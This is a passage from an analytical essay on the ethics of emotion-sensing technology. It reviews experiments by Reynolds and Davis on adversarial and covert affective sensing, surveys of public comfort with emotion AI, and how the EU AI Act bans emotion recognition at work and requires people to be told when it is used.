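A better experiment would vary the parts of the contract independently. Roemmich and Andalibi used a suitable method, the factorial vignette, in which people rate many versions of a short scenario with interchangeable parts. Each participant rated 56 versions, which differed in setting, type of data and purpose. This took 24 minutes on average in a pilot. In the representative sample, changing only the purpose shifted average comfort with an employer's system by up to ten points on a hundred-point scale, so the contract's clause about use may well have mattered in 2004.

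They did not vary the other parts of the contract. All participants were to assume that they had consented, that the employer or healthcare provider would keep the data indefinitely, and that it would not normally share it. Roemmich and Andalibi encouraged other researchers to vary consent and data handling. For the music website, a study could use these versions:

| Ingredient | Versions to compare |
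|---|---|
| Use of the data | Not mentioned; recommendations only; sale to advertisers |
| Access | Not mentioned; the listener alone; all members |
| Identity | Stored with the listener's name; stored without it |
| Track record | Not mentioned; a month of kept promises |
| Consent | Sensing starts unasked; sensing starts after the listener agrees |

These make 72 combinations, but each person could rate a random eight. The versions about advertisers would test disclosure directly. If people value openness for its own sake, a website that discloses that it sells the data should get higher ratings than one that doesn't mention it. If it gets lower ratings, the favourable terms are the more likely explanation for the 2004 result. Scenarios that mention fewer terms should include some neutral text about the website, so that people can't infer the contract from the scenario's length.

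The analysis would have to account for which answers came from the same person. Roemmich and Andalibi did this with a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant their own baseline. The similarity between one person's answers weakens the 2004 result, but it would help here. Someone who dislikes all cameras would dislike them in every version, so comparing that person's ratings across versions would cancel out the dislike. With 64 people, four ratings each and a correlation of 0.7 between one person's ratings, showing everyone two scenarios with a contract and two without would cut the margin of error to about a third of what it was in 2004. However, participants might notice what is changing and guess the purpose of the study. Researchers could check for this by separately analysing the first scenario each person saw, before they had anything to compare it with.

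To limit dropout, they could copy Zhou and Fishbach, who halved it with two simple instructions, including one that told people beforehand how important it was not to quit. They should also report how many people dropped out of each condition.

A study of preference has to offer a choice. Researchers could give participants two versions of a working music player, identical except that one comes with a contract, and let them install either or neither. They could then vary the terms to test whether people who choose the contract have read it.

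## When the sensor serves an opponent or an employer

In a doctoral thesis supervised by Picard, Reynolds (2005) studied adversarial uses of affective computing, in which someone uses an emotion-sensing system to hinder the person it senses. A poker player would have a reason to use such a system to read an opponent's nerves, and an interviewer who doubts an applicant's story might have one too. The operator of the website in the 2004 questionnaire had no reason to hinder the listener.

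Adversarial use is a hard test for the ethical contract because people can know all the terms and still be harmed by them. Poker players might learn from a contract exactly who sees their emotional data and why, and they would still lose money. Job applicants might read the terms, object to them and sign anyway because they need the job.

People put at a disadvantage by a sensor don't always have grounds to complain. Poker players agree to face opponents who are trying to beat them, and some would accept a disclosed handicap for a bigger prize. An applicant who lies in an interview can hardly object that a sensor made lying harder. An honest applicant who gets nervous easily has a much better complaint, since the interviewer may mistake nervousness for deceit. The contract's clause about the sensor's purpose would not help this applicant, because the interviewer would be using the sensor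 as intended, to catch liars.

Employers are harder to classify, since Reynolds's definition depends on what the person using the system wants to achieve. In an article published by the University of Michigan School of Information, Nazanin Andalibi describes a study with Karen Boyd of patent applications for emotion-sensing systems in the workplace. The applicants claimed that their inventions would support employees' well-being and keep workplaces safe, but also help employers decide whom to promote or fire. An employer could install such a system to look after its staff and later use the same records to choose whom to fire.

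### Three contests

Reynolds ran three experiments with working systems, in which the parties exchanged all information by computer. In the first, people did a tedious quiz and could earn more by overstating how many problems they had solved. The second was a job interview in which some applicants hid or distorted information. Interviewers earned a reward for hiring honest people, and applicants earned one for getting the job. In the third, people played a simple poker-like game against an adversary who had extra information about either their emotions or the state of the game.

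If players in the poker design objected as strongly to an opponent who knew more about the game as to one who knew about their feelings, their complaint would be about an unfair advantage rather than emotional privacy.

Reynolds expected people to perform worse when a system sent information about their emotions to an adversary, and to judge the ethics of that system differently from those of a comparable one that didn't. Earlier work on the ethics of polygraphs had focused on accuracy. Reynolds also wanted to consider other variables, such as context and who had power over whom.

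The results did not fit the hypothesis neatly. Reynolds describes "a complex situation" in which the context of use strongly influenced what participants reported about the ethics. This makes it harder to write one good contract for a sensor. A promise that only the other party will see the data might reassure a patient talking to a doctor, but a poker player is worried about the other party seeing it.

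Reynolds also proposed a procedure, called dimensional metaethics, for anticipating ethical problems with affective computing. The name is slightly confusing because metaethics usually studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, while a procedure for spotting problems before a product reaches its users belongs to applied ethics. "Dimensional" fits Reynolds's interest in how ethical judgments change with variables such as context and power. A designer who thought this way would have to consider more than the intended user, since an employer might one day use the same sensor on employees.

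### A quiz that made cheating easy

Philip Davis, a master's student supervised by Picard, began a quiz experiment with Reynolds and then turned it into a study of guilt. Davis (2005) describes the procedure in *Eliciting and Detecting Affect in Covert and Ethically Sensitive Situations*. Each of the 56 participants worked alone in an office, wearing electrodes that measured heartbeat and skin conductivity. They had five minutes to search 30 grids of numbers, each containing one pair that added up to ten. They were paid $5 and had a one-in-three chance of winning another $1.50 for every pair they reported.

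A control group handed in its answers for checking. Everyone else shredded theirs before reporting a score, so nobody could catch them cheating. Some of these people had also chosen a charity. In one group, the charity's possible prize grew with the participant's. In another, it shrank as the participant's grew, so cheating took money from the charity.

| Group | People | Average score reported | Davis's estimate of cheats |
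|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14 | 11.1 | Cheating not possible |
| No charity | 12 | 12.1 | 13.7% |
| Charity gains | 13 | 13.7 | 39.1% |
| Charity loses | 17 | 15.1 | 66.6% |

The estimates are rough. Davis took the midpoint between a low and a high figure, the groups were small, and people playing for a charity may simply have tried harder. Still, Davis had expected the least cheating where the charity would lose. In an online survey, 100 people each rated how likely they would be to cheat in one of the three situations, and the ratings were also lowest for that one. The survey used different people from the quiz, so it doesn't show that anyone mispredicted their own behavior, but it is another reason for caution about the imaginary scenarios of 2004.

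After reporting their scores, participants had to think about whether they had been honest. Their skin conductivity during this period, compared with an earlier baseline, tended to be higher in the groups where Davis estimated more guilt. Only 16 of the 56 recordings were usable, mostly because the device had stopped too early, and the difference between the two charity groups could easily have been due to chance. Davis had no measure of any individual's guilt, and estimated each group's guilt from the suspected rate of cheating and from online surveys about how guilty people would feel.

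The sensor may instead have picked up hope or suspense, since participants did this thinking just before they clicked a button to find out whether they had won. The groups that claimed higher scores were waiting for bigger prizes, worth about $23 on average where the charity lost and $17 in the control group. Davis sensibly decided against building a "guilt detector" from so little data, but an employer with a commercial one might not know that the signal could have another explanation.

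Reynolds added a questionnaire to the quiz, and participants filled it in before learning what they had won. Its nine questions had eight-point scales and a "no opinion" option. They covered whether the method of observation was ethical, fair and respectful, and whether it had helped or hindered the participant. One was whether people would prefer a situation with or without emotion sensors. That question and the working sensors were both improvements on the 2004 study.

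The consent form for the quiz was itself a kind of explicit contract, but it informed participants poorly. It gave the purpose as improving "software and Web site interfaces". It stated that the researchers would record video and audio, but a later screen stated that they would record neither. In one place the form stated that the researchers would store the data permanently in a private archive, and in another that they would destroy the records after the analysis.

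Davis concealed the purpose because people in the pilots had guessed that the study was about cheating. They guessed partly because the registration page mentioned ethics, so Davis removed the word. Participants learned the true purpose afterwards. They could withdraw at any time and have their records destroyed, which the 2004 contract did not offer its imaginary listener. None of this explains why the promises about video and storage contradicted each other, and a participant who read everything carefully could not have known which to believe.

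### Sensing through an ordinary mouse

In the other experiment, Davis analysed how 96 people moved a computer mouse, which required no electrodes. The data came from a study at ETH Zurich, where researchers had shown the participants film clips to put them in different moods and then asked them to buy office supplies from a website. The participants knew that sensors on their bodies were measuring their breathing, heart rate, sweating and frowning. They did not know that the study was about emotion, or that the computer was recording the mouse, until the researchers told them afterwards.

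Davis was looking for signs of arousal (how worked up or calm a person is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). People in the pleasant and calm condition, who had watched landscapes and animals set to classical music, moved the mouse more slowly than the others. During the first minute of shopping, the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.03 for comparisons with the other three mood groups and 0.10 for the control group. Over the whole task, none of the differences in speed was significant at the usual 0.05 level. Davis concluded that speed and acceleration rise with arousal, but found no relation between mouse movements and valence.

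The finding about arousal depends heavily on that one calm group. A documentary about a Belgian mining slum should have produced a calm but unpleasant mood, yet viewers did not report feeling calmer than before. The study also compared group averages, which is far from reading one person's mood. At best, the mouse might show that a shopper is worked up, but not whether the shopper is delighted or furious.

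Even a weak signal mattered because almost every desktop computer had a mouse. Unlike the group's earlier pressure-sensitive mouse, Davis's method would work on equipment people already owned, with nothing to alert them to the sensing. Davis thought this raised the question of whether anyone should do covert sensing at all, but did not address it in the thesis.

Design contractualism relies on agreement between designers and users, and hidden sensing removes most of the basis for that agreement. If a website secretly timed their use of the mouse to detect agitation, users could shop there for years without finding out, so they could not discover an implicit contract through experience. An explicit contract would help, but a designer who wants to sense people secretly will not write one.

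Reynolds and Picard could still object to secret sensing on their principle that a practice must be justifiable to each person. Nobody can avoid a burden they don't know about, so almost anyone would have grounds to reject a general rule allowing websites or employers to sense emotions in secret. A short experiment that ends with an explanation is easier to justify, particularly if an ethics committee has approved it and participants can have their data deleted. An employer's monitoring may have neither safeguard.

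The MIT Media Lab policy on affective computing is the closest thing to a later position from Picard on consent. Its current version, which cites a 2020 paper, describes participants as "willing, informed" in all cases. The guilt quiz didn't meet that standard, unless participants count as "informed" when researchers explain the real purpose at the end. Under the policy, artificial intelligence should also remain subordinate to human values, but that principle doesn't settle whose values should prevail when an employer wants the data and an employee doesn't.

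Outside the laboratory, people may not know there is anything to consent to. Noura Howell, a researcher quoted by Georgia Tech (2025), said that emotion-sensing AI has influenced decisions in hiring, education, mental health and public safety, though most people do not know it exists. Howell and two doctoral students held workshops around Atlanta where people could try the technology and discuss their concerns.

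### What people accept, and from whom

Recent surveys support Reynolds's finding that context matters. *Feeling unheard* (2025), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion detection in 11 settings. Comfort was low in all of them, though highest in health care. Job interviews were among the settings that made people especially uneasy. People were somewhat more comfortable with a system that detected happiness or surprise than with one that detected other emotions.

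The answers also varied by group. People with disabilities were less comfortable than others. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, but not in job interviews or public spaces, perhaps because a misreading there could harm them more. An average rating like the one in the 2004 study can hide such differences, but a theory that requires justification to each person must account for them.

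Roemmich and Andalibi looked more closely at purpose. Most judgments in their survey were unfavourable even though every scenario assumed consent, so consent alone would not have been enough to make the respondents comfortable.

At work, people were more favourable to purposes such as improving safety or providing mental health support to a whole group than to an employer using the technology for medical diagnosis. People who trusted employers and healthcare providers with sensitive information judged the systems differently from people who didn't. The minority sample, which included people with mental illness, worried more about privacy than the representative sample but was more positive about purposes that might improve support or care. This complicates the case for refusing the technology on behalf of vulnerable people, since some of them may want those benefits.

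Roemmich and Andalibi use the term "emotional privacy" for control over information about one's emotions together with freedom from emotional manipulation. The philosopher Prégent (2026) also made the concept the subject of *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University on emotion recognition technology. A contract about access to emotional information can miss manipulation. For example, a manager who is allowed to see that an employee is anxious could choose that moment to demand unpaid overtime without breaking any rule about access.

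Manipulation was also the main worry in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a British study by Bakir and colleagues (2024). They held ten focus groups with 46 people, then surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults about ten uses of the technology. They included both positive and negative statements to avoid leading people towards a gloomy answer. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through "emotoys", which respond to a child's face and voice. In the focus groups, people feared that such systems would covertly exploit users' weaknesses. The toys are a difficult case for any contract because a parent would accept the terms, but the toy would monitor the child.

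### A duty to tell and a ban

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

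The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. Its preamble counts excitement as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The operator of the 2004 music website would therefore have to tell the listener about the camera. A system that only checked whether a driver was falling asleep would not meet the definition.

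The duty to inform resembles the ethical contract but improves on it by covering everyone exposed to the system, so the friend sitting next to the listener would also have to be told. But Article 50 requires much less explanation than Reynolds and Picard wanted. A deployer must disclose that the system is operating and follow data protection law, but the article does not require it to justify its choices to the people being sensed. The duty also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, provided that there are safeguards. The military research call that worried Reynolds and Picard in 2004 included detecting criminal intent, so secret sensing may still be allowed in one of the settings where they feared it most.

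Under the ban, an employee can't make a prohibited system lawful by agreeing to it. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include doubts about the technology's reliability and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The concern about power is close to the contractualist point that agreement means little if people have no acceptable way to refuse. Andalibi called the ban a step in the right direction, though "not perfect", and wanted the United States to do better. Britain had no law specifically about emotion recognition when Bakir and colleagues wrote, although its data protection regulator had warned against high-risk uses.

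A ban also has drawbacks. Some employees might welcome a system that noticed when they were too stressed, and the minority sample in Roemmich and Andalibi's survey suggests that such people exist. The exceptions may allow some of these systems, but they match public opinion only partly, at least if Europeans resemble the Americans in that survey. Participants viewed workplace safety uses relatively favorably and medical diagnosis by employers unfavorably. Employers could also abuse the exceptions, since one that wants to watch its staff has an incentive to describe the system as a safety measure.

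One weakness of Reynolds's definition of adversarial use is that it requires a goal of hindering the person sensed, which a company can deny having. A company could break the Act's rule on manipulation without that goal. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed covering systems that distort people's behaviour whatever their makers intended. The final Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

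These rules would apply very differently to commercial versions of Reynolds's experiments, depending on the setting. The European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment, so an employer could not use an emotion sensor to look for dishonest applicants, even if the applicants agreed. The workplace ban would not cover a gambling website that read players' faces and passed the results to their opponents. If the website did not break the rule on manipulation, Article 50 would require it to tell players about the sensor, and they could then decide whether to play.
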